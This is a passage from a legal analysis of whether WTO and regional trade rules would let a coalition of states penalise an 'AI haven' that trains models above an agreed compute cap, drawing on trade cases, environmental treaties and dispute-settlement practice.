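Governments already treat access to advanced AI as a security matter. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s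 newest AI models over security risks* that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier AI.

The government cited national security authorities but gave Anthropic no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique it reviewed had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

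A Coalition state could cite the directive to show that its concern about AI is sincere and not a pretext for restricting trade. A major government was willing to disrupt one of its own leading companies over the possible misuse of a model. This supports the claim that control over AI can be an essential security interest, and it makes penalty A more plausible as a way to protect that interest.

The order does not help to prove an emergency, because it is not evidence about relations between the Coalition state and the haven. It applied to people from every foreign country, including close American allies, and US relations with those countries had not collapsed over Fable 5. It also restricted an American company's exports, whereas penalty A would restrict imports from a haven.

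One government also cannot change what the exception means by acting as if it were broader. Under the law of treaties, the parties' later practice can guide interpretation when it establishes that they agree on a meaning. The 2019 panel found no such agreement about the security exceptions, and the later American measures led to complaints from China, Hong Kong, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. Even if dozens of governments restricted foreign AI, a panel would still ask whether they believed the WTO text allowed it and whether other members agreed.

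The directive is also a poor model for a government that expects to defend itself before a panel. A letter with no specific explanation might be lawful at home, but a Coalition state that was not close to war would have to explain much more to the panel. A dated record of its dealings with the haven, including refused inspections, broken agreements and withdrawn diplomats, would help it more than examples of other countries' AI restrictions.

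## Does it help that the penalty enforces an international treaty?

An AI treaty would give a Coalition state useful evidence in a WTO dispute, but it would not be a defence in itself. The only outside treaties that GATT's general and security exceptions mention are commodity agreements and the United Nations Charter. The state would still have to justify its penalty under one of the exceptions or persuade other governments to approve it.

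In the running example, the haven never joined the treaty. A different haven might have ratified it, accepting both the cap on computing power and the sanctions for breaking it, and then let a company train a model far above the cap. Under WTO case law, that haven could probably still sue over the penalty, which seems unfair because it had agreed to the penalty.

### When the haven agreed to the sanctions

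Suppose the treaty lets its members ban AI services from any member that breaks the cap. A Coalition state that imposed penalty A on this haven could argue that the haven had given up its right to sue. It could also argue that, by ratifying the treaty, the two states had changed their WTO duties towards each other.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, lets some members of a treaty change it among themselves if the treaty allows such changes. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits them, the change must not affect the other members' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A ban on one consenting haven's AI services might meet those conditions, since it takes little or nothing from anyone else.

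*Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015) tested both arguments. Peru charged extra duties on imports such as sugar and maize under a price range system, which used formulas to recalculate a floor price every six months and a reference price every two weeks. Guatemala complained that WTO farm rules prohibit such variable levies. But in December 2011 the two countries had signed a free trade agreement which said that Peru "may maintain" the system and that the agreement would prevail over WTO rules if they conflicted.

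*Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA?* (2014), an IELP Blog post on the panel's report, distinguishes giving up the right to a panel from consenting to the duties. In the post's view, the words about Peru's system are hard to read as a promise not to sue, but Guatemala did agree to let Peru keep the system for at least some products.

On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body rejected Peru's claim that Guatemala had sued in bad faith. A member can give up its right to bring a dispute, but it must do so clearly. The agreement between Peru and Guatemala expressly let a complaining country take its case to the WTO. The Appellate Body added that it would judge good faith by what members had done under the WTO's own dispute rules. Even an explicit promise not to sue might therefore carry little weight if it appeared only in an AI treaty.

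Peru also failed to show that the agreement had changed the two countries' WTO obligations. The Appellate Body doubted that the agreement allowed import duties that broke WTO rules, because the agreement confirmed both countries' existing WTO rights. Even if it did allow them, the Appellate Body was not convinced that Article 41 applied, because the WTO agreements have their own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements, which prevail over the general rule. Peru also cited the principle that a state's consent can excuse an act that would otherwise wrong it. The Appellate Body found this irrelevant to its task of interpreting terms such as "variable import levies".

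A second IELP Blog post, *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), concludes that a side agreement can change WTO duties only where WTO law allows it. The post notes that this seems to reject an argument made by Joost Pauwelyn and other scholars. It might have relied on the narrower ground that Peru's agreement did not meet the conditions in Article 41.

The ruling leaves the Coalition a little room. Peru had not ratified the free trade agreement, so the agreement was not in force, and the Appellate Body could have decided the case without its remarks about Article 41. A Coalition state would have a much better case than Peru's if it relied on a treaty that was in force, named the penalties and ruled out WTO complaints about them. But the Appellate Body's reasoning about the WTO's own provisions did not depend on whether the agreement was in force, and a later panel would want a good reason to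 depart from that reasoning.

Putting the AI rules into a free trade agreement would not solve the problem. GATT Article XXIV lets members depart from some WTO rules when they form a free trade area. A government that relies on the article must show that it introduced the measure as part of forming the area, and that the members could not have formed the area without the measure. It would be odd to claim that two countries could not form a free trade area unless one of them could ban the other's AI. The Appellate Body also said the article is not a broad defence for measures that cut back members' WTO rights.

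The haven's consent to the AI treaty still has practical value. The treaty could set up its own tribunal with the power to order the haven to drop its WTO case, and to suspend the haven's vote on new standards if it refused. The haven would also find it awkward to tell a WTO panel that the standards were arbitrary, or the deadline too short, after accepting both.

### When the haven never joined

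Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and the haven in the running example can rely on this rule. The haven and the Coalition state are both parties to the WTO agreements, but the haven has not joined the AI treaty. The WTO agreements therefore govern trade between them, regardless of how many other governments have signed the AI treaty.

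The Coalition state might instead ask a panel to interpret WTO rules in light of the AI treaty. The European Union made a similar argument in *EC – Biotech* (2006), when Argentina, Canada and the United States challenged its handling of genetically modified products. It relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Biosafety Protocol, a later agreement on modified organisms. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of other international rules that apply "in the relations between the parties", so the panel had to decide which parties that phrase referred to.

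The WTO panel decided that "the parties" meant every party to the treaty under interpretation, in this case every WTO member. The United States had signed the biodiversity convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Argentina and Canada had signed the protocol without ratifying it, and the United States had not signed it, although it took part in the protocol's information-sharing system. The panel therefore had no duty to take either treaty into account. It could not see why a state would agree to let treaties it had rejected affect the meaning of one it had joined. A haven could likewise attend the AI treaty's meetings, or even sign the treaty without ratifying it, without giving the Coalition the argument that a panel must take the treaty into account.

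The European Union also argued that precaution in the face of uncertain risk had become a general principle of international law, which would bind every country. The panel declined to decide whether it had. Many environmental treaties contained some version of the principle, but no international court had yet authoritatively recognized it. A Coalition that claimed a general legal duty to restrain AI would have far less to cite than the European Union did.

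An outside treaty can still help in a smaller way. The panel said it could consult one much as it would a dictionary, for evidence of a word's ordinary meaning. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body had used environmental treaties to confirm that "exhaustible natural resources" include living ones. An AI treaty could support the view that harm from an unsupervised model is a danger to life or public order, and it would show that many governments take the danger seriously. But a sensible haven would concede most of that and argue that the penalty was unnecessary.

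The *EC – Biotech* panel did not decide what happens when an outside treaty binds every government in the dispute but not every WTO member. A Coalition state would face that situation if it penalized a haven that had joined the AI treaty. In Peru's case, the Appellate Body later expressed reservations about any approach that would give WTO rules different meanings for different members, which is discouraging for the Coalition state.

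### Why punishing a breach is not a defence

Mexico defended a trade restriction as treaty enforcement in *Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006). From January 2002 it charged a 20 percent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax stopped almost all American exports of high-fructose corn syrup to Mexico. Mexico said the United States had broken its promises on sugar under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and had then blocked a NAFTA panel by refusing to appoint panelists. Mexico relied on GATT Article XX(d), the general exception for measures necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations that are consistent with GATT.

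The WTO Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" in Article XX(d) means the domestic law of the state that invokes the exception, not another state's treaty obligations. The examples in the clause, such as customs enforcement and patents, are matters that governments regulate at home. The drafters mentioned international agreements explicitly when they wanted to include them, as in the exception for commodity agreements. The panel had also reasoned that nobody can predict whether an international countermeasure will work. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a measure can be designed to secure compliance without being certain to succeed. But because "laws or regulations" covers only domestic law, even excellent evidence that trade penalties change havens' behaviour would not bring the penalties within Article XX(d).

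Mexico cited *US – Shrimp*, in which a turtle convention had played some part. The Appellate Body answered that the United States had been defending its own domestic law there. The convention mattered only under the chapeau, as evidence of whether the discrimination was arbitrary. An AI treaty could help the Coalition in the same way, as evidence that it had negotiated seriously before restricting trade.

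The Appellate Body was also concerned that, if Mexico was right, panels would have to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, although the WTO's dispute system exists to settle disputes about WTO rules. In an AI case, the panel would have to work out how much computation a firm had used and whether the AI treaty allowed it. *Soda Pop!* (2006), an IELP Blog post written when the report came out, interpreted the ruling as a definitive refusal to apply law from outside the WTO.

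That reading goes slightly too far. The Appellate Body left open whether a legal obstacle might stop a panel from ruling in other circumstances, and it noted that no NAFTA panel had decided the broader dispute. A Coalition state that had already won a ruling against the haven at the AI treaty's tribunal would be in a stronger position than Mexico was, although Article XX(d) would still not cover its penalty. WTO members adopted the report on 24 March 2006, according to USTR's *Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages*, and Mexico removed the tax in January 2007.

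#### The ban on self-help

If the "laws" in Article XX(d) included treaty obligations, they would include WTO obligations too. A government could then punish a breach of WTO rules as soon as it decided one had occurred. Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO agreement on how members bring cases, forbids this. A member must seek redress for a WTO breach through the dispute system, and it may retaliate only with the WTO's authorization.

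Suppose the haven also keeps out the Coalition state's AI services, in breach of the haven's GATS commitments. The Coalition state must take that complaint to a WTO panel. It can't raise its tariff on garments unilaterally and cite the haven's breach as justification.

#### Turning the treaty into domestic law

A treaty rule can fall under Article XX(d) if a state has made it part of its own law. India made this argument in *India – Solar Cells*, claiming that its rule favouring Indian-made cells secured compliance with a duty to ensure ecologically sustainable growth. It cited the UN climate convention, the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, its Electricity Act and several national plans.

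The WTO Appellate Body accepted that a treaty can enter domestic law through legislation or executive action, or automatically in some legal systems, but the result must be a reasonably specific rule of conduct. Panels consider how binding and precise the rule is, whether a competent authority adopted it, whether a court can enforce it and what penalties it carries, though a rule need not meet all of these criteria. India's plans mostly set out aims. Its Electricity Act did require officials to prepare and publish an energy policy, but the preference for local solar cells did not enforce that duty.

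A computing cap is much more precise than a duty of sustainable growth, because a training run either exceeds it or does not. The Coalition state would still have to choose which law it claims to enforce. If its statute only caps training at home, a firm that trains in the haven has not broken it. If the statute bans AI from uncertified states, the statute itself probably breaches WTO rules, and Article XX(d) does not protect the enforcement of such a law.

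The best choice is a statute that bans selling access to any model trained above the cap, wherever the developer is. For penalty A, the state would rely on the matching exception in GATS. The panel in Argentina's tax haven case largely accepted a defence under that exception before it reached the chapeau. The state could argue that it must block all of the haven's models because nobody there can verify how developers trained them. As with the life and health defence, that argument weakens if the haven's firms offer full inspection. The state cannot defend penalty C this way, because a flower grower has not broken an AI law.

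### The argument from countermeasures

Outside the WTO, international law often allows a state injured by another's breach to suspend some of its own obligations towards that state until it complies. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The suspended obligation doesn't have to be the same kind as the one breached, so a state could in principle respond to a broken computing cap with a tariff on garments.

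A Coalition lawyer would argue that states kept this right when they joined the WTO, because Article 23 covers breaches of WTO rules and the haven has broken a different treaty. States do not usually lose a basic right merely because a treaty does not mention it.

The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in 2020, in a case about the blockade of Qatar. The four blockading states had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. They called the closure a countermeasure against breaches unrelated to aviation, and said that the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization therefore could not hear Qatar's complaint. The court held that the council could hear the complaint, and could examine matters outside aviation as far as necessary to decide an aviation dispute. By the same reasoning, a WTO panel could examine an alleged breach of an AI treaty while deciding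 a trade dispute.

But the court was interpreting a different treaty, and did not rule that the countermeasures were lawful. The Appellate Body had already said in Mexico's case that it saw no basis in the WTO's dispute rules for deciding non-WTO disputes. A panel would probably follow the Appellate Body, so the same penalty might be lawful as a countermeasure under general international law and still be found to breach WTO rules.

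Countermeasures would work only against a haven that had joined the AI treaty, since a state that never accepted the computing cap has not broken it. Each Coalition state would also have to show that the haven's breach injured it. This should be easier than it sounds, because a computing cap works much like a disarmament treaty. When one member of such a treaty cheats, every other member has less reason to keep its promises, and the Commission's articles treat all of them as injured.

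### Treaties that already restrict trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for a Coalition. Its negotiators feared that producers would move to countries outside the treaty, which is nearly the same as the worry about AI havens. Article 4 therefore requires members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members and exports to them.

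Article 4 also covers goods that contain the chemicals, and members listed such goods, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. It also required members to study a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with an ozone-destroying solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. The pump with a model in its controller is like the refrigerator, and the impeller designed with AI is like the cleaned electronic part.

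A non-member could keep trading if the protocol's members found that it fully complied with the controls and had supplied data to prove it. This matters under the chapeau because a country's treatment depends on its conduct rather than its membership. A Coalition could copy the exemption by certifying any state that met the oversight standards, as Trager and colleagues propose, whether or not it had joined the AI treaty.

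Two other environmental treaties take different approaches:

- **CITES**, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, lets members trade with a non-member whose authorities issue documents comparable to the convention's permits. Its standing committee can also recommend that members suspend trade with a country that lacks adequate wildlife laws. This is quite close to jurisdictional certification, but the suspension covers only species listed under the convention.
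- **The Basel Convention** of 1989 forbids members to trade hazardous waste with non-members, unless they have a separate agreement that protects the environment equally well. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so the ban applies to American waste.

No WTO panel has ruled against restrictions under these treaties, because no government has asked one to. The lack of cases shows that governments can tolerate such restrictions for decades, and that even a country as litigious as the United States may prefer to make separate arrangements, but it does not show that the restrictions are lawful. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, so hardly any government is left outside it to complain. Most of the goods it restricts are harmful substances or products containing them, so the general exceptions have a good chance of covering them. A complainant would also have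 faced bad publicity.

A Coalition would have fewer of these advantages. If 40 WTO members joined an AI treaty, more than 120 would remain outside it, and any of them could bring a case. Penalty A at least targets the dangerous product, but the tariff on garments and flowers has no counterpart in the three environmental treaties.

### What legal cover could the Coalition obtain?

A Coalition that doesn't want to depend on the exceptions could ask other governments to approve its penalties in advance. The prospects in this table are inferences from the voting rules and governments' recent behavior.

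| Legal cover | Votes needed | Would it work against a haven outside the AI treaty? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision | 9 of 15, with no veto | Yes | Poor, unless the haven has no powerful friends |
| WTO waiver | Three-quarters of all members; consensus in practice | Yes | Poor now, better if most members join the AI treaty |
| Authoritative interpretation | Three-quarters of all members; consensus in practice | Yes | Very poor |
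| Plurilateral agreement within the WTO | Consensus | No | Very poor |

#### A Security Council decision

GATT Article XXI(c) and its GATS counterpart exempt action taken under the UN Charter, and under Article 103 of the Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. Nearly every state belongs to the UN and has agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a Council decision is the one way to bind a haven that has refused to sign an AI treaty.

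The exception refers to "obligations", so the Council's resolution should order states to impose the penalty rather than recommend it. An order to block a haven's AI services would cover penalty A, but not a garment tariff that a Coalition state added on its own.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a UN Security Council resolution. If the haven is one of them, or a close ally of one, a resolution against it would probably be vetoed. The Council might find it easier to adopt general rules than to punish a named country. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to supervise its developers, and the Council could later consider sanctions against any that refused.

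#### A waiver like the one for conflict diamonds

Governments set up the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds, after rebel groups in Africa had sold diamonds to pay for their wars. Participating governments certify each shipment and refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. In May 2003 WTO members waived the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on import and export restrictions for the participants that had asked. They backdated the waiver to January and have since renewed it.

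Members deliberately did not say whether the scheme breached WTO rules, and described the waiver as a matter of legal certainty. A Coalition could ask for the same wording. If it failed to get the waiver, it could still argue that its penalties were lawful without one, although the haven would cite the failed request.

Formally, three-quarters of all WTO members, or 125 of the 166, can grant a waiver in exceptional circumstances. In practice, members seek consensus, which any government at the meeting can block by objecting. The haven would object, so the Coalition would have to call for a vote.

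Many governments would resist a vote whatever they thought about AI. Naidu (2026), in *Mapping of Member Submissions on WTO Reform*, reports that the African Group and the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states refuse to accept any weakening of consensus, because consensus protects small countries from powerful ones. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 42 members could defeat the waiver by abstaining, and the African Group alone has more than 40.

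Diamonds were also an easier case. The waiver concerned a single product and a small share of world trade, and few governments wanted to be seen defending the rebels' income. A haven's AI might have paying customers in most of the voting countries. The Coalition would need a waiver for services as well as goods, and it would have to seek renewals because every waiver has an end date. Its chances would be best if it asked for a waiver covering only penalty A and goods that contain the model, after a large majority of WTO members had joined the AI treaty. The waiver would then mostly confirm what those members had already accepted.

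#### An authoritative interpretation

WTO members can also adopt a binding interpretation of the exceptions, which would need no renewal. But the voting rule and preference for consensus are the same as for a waiver, and the American request for an interpretation of the security exceptions has already stalled.

WTO members may use an interpretation only to clarify the existing text, because the WTO agreement forbids them from using one to get around the amendment procedure. They could reasonably declare that a threat to "life or health" includes danger from advanced AI, but this would help the Coalition only slightly, since a panel would probably agree anyway. Declaring that a tariff on flowers is "necessary" to protect life would look much more like an amendment.

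#### A plurilateral agreement

A plurilateral agreement binds only the WTO members that accept it. If the Coalition and a haven both accepted one that listed the penalties, the penalties would have a basis in WTO law, and the haven could no longer dismiss them as part of an outside treaty. But a haven that stayed out would keep all its existing rights, so this option would not help against the haven in the running example.

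The Coalition would also need the consensus of all WTO members to add the agreement to the WTO's rules. Naidu's survey shows that India, the African Group, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states defend that requirement, while the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States want a way around members that block new agreements. Even the agreement on electronic commerce, which imposes no penalties, is still blocked. The Coalition's members could sign their agreement outside the WTO instead, but a panel would probably treat it the same way as Peru's free trade agreement.

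## What can a haven do if it sues and wins?

A haven that wins a WTO case receives no damages, and nobody can force the Coalition state to lift its penalty. The panel only recommends that the state follow the rules. If the state refuses, the haven may eventually get permission to retaliate, which helps a large economy much more than a small one. Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to halt the process before retaliation is authorized. The haven's gains therefore depend on which government it sues, how much the two trade, and which other treaties they have both joined.

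### From complaint to retaliation

The haven would first ask the Coalition state for consultations. If they have not settled the matter after 60 days, the haven can request a panel. The Coalition state can block the first request, but if the haven asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every WTO member, including the haven, opposes it. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the two governments held talks over American tariffs on 25 September 2026 and that the United States objected to Brazil's first panel request on 24 November.

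The table below compares the official timetable with two cases: Antigua's complaint about the American ban on remote gambling and China's complaint about tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act. The dates for Antigua's case come from WTO Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) follows China's case from complaint to appeal.

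| Stage | Official time | Gambling case | Inflation Reduction Act case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | Requested March 2003 | Requested March 2024 |
| Panel | 6 months, 9 at most | Report November 2004 | Set up September 2024, report January 2026 |
| Appeal | 60 days, 90 at most | Report April 2005 | Filed February 2026, no one to hear it |
| Time to comply | Usually up to 15 months | Arbitrator set the period in August 2005 | Not reached |
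| Dispute over compliance | 90 days | Report March 2007 | Not reached |
| Size of retaliation | 60 days | Decision December 2007 | Not reached |

Antigua waited four years and nine months to learn how much retaliation it was allowed, even though the Appellate Body was still hearing appeals then. China waited 22 months just to get a panel report.

The Coalition state can keep its penalty in place the whole time. If it lifts the penalty at the end of the compliance period, it normally owes nothing for the sales the haven's firms already lost. That would hurt an AI developer more than a garment maker, because the model it was selling when the ban began would be obsolete several years later. A Coalition that only wanted to keep one dangerous model off its market for a few years could do so even if it lost at every stage.

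### Appeals into the void

China's case stopped on 23 February 2026, when the United States appealed the panel's 30 January report to an Appellate Body that has no members. WTO members normally adopt a panel report within 60 days unless they reject it by consensus, but they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The day after appealing, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

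Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The report does not bind the United States, and China cannot ask for permission to retaliate. A Coalition state could do the same to a ruling in favour of a haven by sending a short letter. Naidu counts more than thirty reports that losing governments have appealed in this way. Developing countries appealed over half of them, so the tactic is no longer limited to the United States.

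There is little sign that the Appellate Body will be restored. The United States blocked the proposal to start selecting new members for the hundredth time in September 2026 (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*) and for the 102nd time on 24 November. By then 132 WTO members were sponsoring the proposal, but appointments need consensus. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also opposes letting the body operate fully while members are still discussing reform. Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the body to remain inoperative for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025).

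WTO members must use the dispute procedures in good faith, and Naidu suggests that a government that has kept the Appellate Body empty might break that duty by appealing to it. The argument is respectable, but it would apply mainly to the United States, and a losing government could also block a ruling on this point by appealing it to the empty Appellate Body.

A haven can still use an unadopted report in negotiations. China and Türkiye have asked members to put off considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December, while they look for a settlement. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in another dispute, under which either party could later propose the report for adoption unless one of them appealed first. A Coalition state that disliked the publicity of an appeal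 might agree to similar talks with a haven, perhaps offering to admit models that pass inspection. But that state could still end the case at any time by appealing.

### Has the penalizing state joined the interim appeal arrangement?

Some governments have agreed not to appeal into the void against one another. In 2020 they set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which uses the arbitration clause in the WTO's dispute rules to replace the missing appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a standing pool of ten, hear the appeal. Their award is final and does not need adoption by the WTO's members, so the loser cannot block it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can proceed to the usual compliance and retaliation stages.

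The first appeal under the arrangement concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia disagreed with some of the findings but told other WTO members it intended to implement them. The United States, by contrast, has not been obliged to change the tax credits that China challenged.

Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The European Union and its 27 member states account for 28 of those members. A ministerial statement published by Global Affairs Canada in March lists the others at the time, including Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates.

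The MPIA covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it. Any WTO member can join, so a haven that expects penalties should do so before it sues. It could then bring its case against the European Union or Japan and get a binding result, while the same case against the United States might end with an unadopted panel report. Lester points out in *Would the United States Join the MPIA?* that WTO dispute settlement is less effective without American participation. The American absence matters less to a haven than it seems, because the haven can choose whom to sue.

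This could divide a Coalition. Suppose it uses "strong" enforcement, and the haven wins an MPIA case against Japan but never gets a binding ruling against the United States. Japan must then either readmit the haven's AI and risk losing its own certificate, or keep the ban and risk retaliation. The Coalition's founders would need to decide in advance what happens to a member that obeys a WTO ruling.

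### What Antigua got for winning

Retaliation means withdrawing WTO benefits from the losing state, up to the value of the trade it is wrongly blocking. The winner is supposed to start in the sector where the breach occurred, then move to other sectors under the same agreement. It can turn to a different agreement only if those two options are impractical or ineffective.

Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, far more than its whole economy produced, and the United States proposed $500,000. Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008) reports that the arbitrators awarded $21 million. Much of the difference between Antigua's request and the award came from the arbitrators' assumption that the United States would comply by letting Antiguan firms take remote bets on horse races, where its law had favoured American companies, rather than by opening its entire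 gambling market. They therefore valued only that smaller business.

Arbitrators could apply the same reasoning to a haven. If the Coalition state could cure its breach by admitting models that passed an inspection, they might count only the haven's lost sales of those models. They might then exclude its largest and least supervised model, which could be its main export.

Even $21 million in retaliation was hard for Antigua to carry out. It bought much of what it needed from the United States, so raising tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own consumers. Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark but no bite* (2014) explains that the arbitrators therefore let it retaliate through intellectual property. WTO members gave formal permission in January 2013. Antigua could then open what Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights* calls an "internationally-approved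 pirate site" for American music, films and software.

Antigua never did so. American officials warned that government-authorized piracy would put off foreign investors and make a settlement less likely. Infojustice reports that Antigua later announced a new plan to suspend American copyrights by the end of that year, and put its losses at more than $250 million. *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (Jamaica Observer, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the government thought a settlement might take "another generation". *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) found that Antigua was still unpaid in August 2026.

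The two governments blame each other for the failure to settle. Antigua said the American offers were worth less than one percent of the damage, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Antigua says no settlement in sight for longstanding dispute with the US*. The United States says Antigua has rejected all its efforts to settle, as Antigua News Room reports in *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult*. It also points out, correctly, that WTO rules do not provide for payments. The award gave Antigua a right to retaliate rather than a claim to $21 million a year, so talk of an unpaid debt is slightly misleading.

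But governments can agree on payments if the threat of retaliation is serious enough. Brazil won the right to retaliate over American cotton subsidies, including through intellectual property, and published lists of what it would target. The threat was serious because American exporters cared about the Brazilian market. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute.

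Retaliating through intellectual property might be more useful to an AI haven than it was to Antigua. The haven could let local developers train models on films, books and software from the Coalition state without paying for them. That would help the industry the Coalition was trying to restrain, so it might be a stronger threat than a pirate film site. But the permission would apply only inside the haven. Other countries could still keep out infringing copies, and would probably argue about models trained on them. A haven that wanted foreign technology companies to invest would also have to worry about its reputation for protecting their property.

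#### Withdrawing the promise

The United States also responded to Antigua by starting to withdraw the gambling commitment from its services schedule, which GATS allows if a member negotiates compensation with the members affected. USTR argued that the dispute would be moot once the withdrawal was complete.

A Coalition state could try to withdraw its commitment on data processing. It would owe compensation to any affected member, including friendly states that sell far more AI than the haven does, so the total could be large. Withdrawal also would not fully solve the problem, because the most-favoured-nation rule would still apply to penalty A.

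### Compensation without proof of a breach

A haven could avoid arguing about the security exceptions by bringing a non-violation complaint. It would claim that a lawful measure had deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from the Coalition state's promises. If the haven won under GATT, the state could keep the measure, but it would have to seek a satisfactory adjustment, which might include compensation.

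The Biden administration's December 2024 paper on security measures, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, recommends this complaint as a way to rebalance trade without questioning a government's view of its own security. This would suit both sides in some AI disputes, because the Coalition would not have to reveal intelligence about the haven's laboratories or prove an emergency, and the haven would not have to persuade three panellists that the danger was exaggerated.

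Penalty C fits such a complaint best. If the Coalition state had promised to cap its tariff on shirts at 12 percent, the haven could reasonably have expected to sell shirts on those terms, and could hardly have foreseen that its AI laws would change them. Penalty C also has the weakest link to security, so a haven might recover something for the penalty that was hardest to justify.

Penalty A is more difficult. Under GATS the lost benefit must come from a specific commitment, so a haven has no claim against a state that made none on computer services. A state that did make one will answer that nobody selling data processing in 1994 expected to sell advanced AI. The Appellate Body has read old service headings to include new technology, but that does not settle what a government expected to earn from a commitment.

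Complainants have rarely won these cases. In *Japan – Film* (1998), the United States argued that Japanese policies on distribution and retailing had kept out Kodak's film and helped its rival Fuji. The panel wanted detailed proof that particular measures had upset the competitive conditions Americans expected from Japan's tariff commitments, and the United States could not provide it. A small haven would need similar proof for an AI market whose prices and products change every few months.

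Compensation is also of limited value. It usually means lower trade barriers on other products, and the most-favoured-nation rule extends those lower barriers to every other WTO member. If the parties cannot agree on compensation, the haven is left with retaliation and the same difficulties Antigua faced. The losing country can also appeal a non-violation ruling into the void.

Nicaragua's complaint about the 1985 American embargo shows how little a haven may gain even if it wins. The panel was barred from judging the American security claim, but it could still consider whether the embargo had deprived Nicaragua of expected benefits. It decided not to propose a ruling because the United States had said it would not lift the embargo, and permission to retaliate would have been useless when the two countries had almost no trade left to suspend.

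### Promises in digital trade agreements

The haven may have stronger rights under a regional agreement. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which links Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and other mostly Pacific economies, forbids members to treat one another's digital products less favourably than other like digital products. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has a nearly identical clause. Both count a computer program as a digital product if it is produced for sale and can be sent electronically.

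For a haven, this promise has several advantages over GATS. It applies to both goods and services and does not depend on a schedule of sectors. It covers products created in another member's territory as well as those whose developer comes from there, so a model trained in the haven might keep its protection when it runs on servers elsewhere. Downloaded weights fit the definition well, but remote access is a less certain fit because the customer never receives the program.

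The same agreements could also hinder the inspections that a Coalition might offer instead of a ban, because both restrict demands for access to a program's source code as a condition of sale. The USMCA extends this rule to algorithms but lets regulators require access for a specific investigation or examination. The CPTPP rule covers only mass-market software. A Coalition state would have a stronger legal case if it asked to examine a named model for a stated reason than if it demanded every haven firm's code in advance.

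The haven might have a weaker legal case under the CPTPP than at the WTO because of the CPTPP's security exception. Like the USMCA's, the exception has no list of circumstances, so a Coalition state would not have to show that there was an emergency in international relations. A panel might still ask whether the state had acted in good faith, but the haven could not win by proving that the two governments were on friendly terms. The CPTPP's procedure might still suit the haven better, because the losing state could not appeal to a vacant appeal body, as it can at the WTO.

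#### The e-commerce agreement

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is more closely tied to the WTO but would give a haven less protection. The members that adopted interim arrangements for it in March 2026 account for about 70 percent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). It would protect a haven that had joined from customs duties on downloads, but it lacks a general promise of equal treatment for digital products, so it offers little protection against a ban. It also includes the general and security exceptions from GATT and GATS, so a Coalition state could raise much the same defences as it could before a WTO panel.

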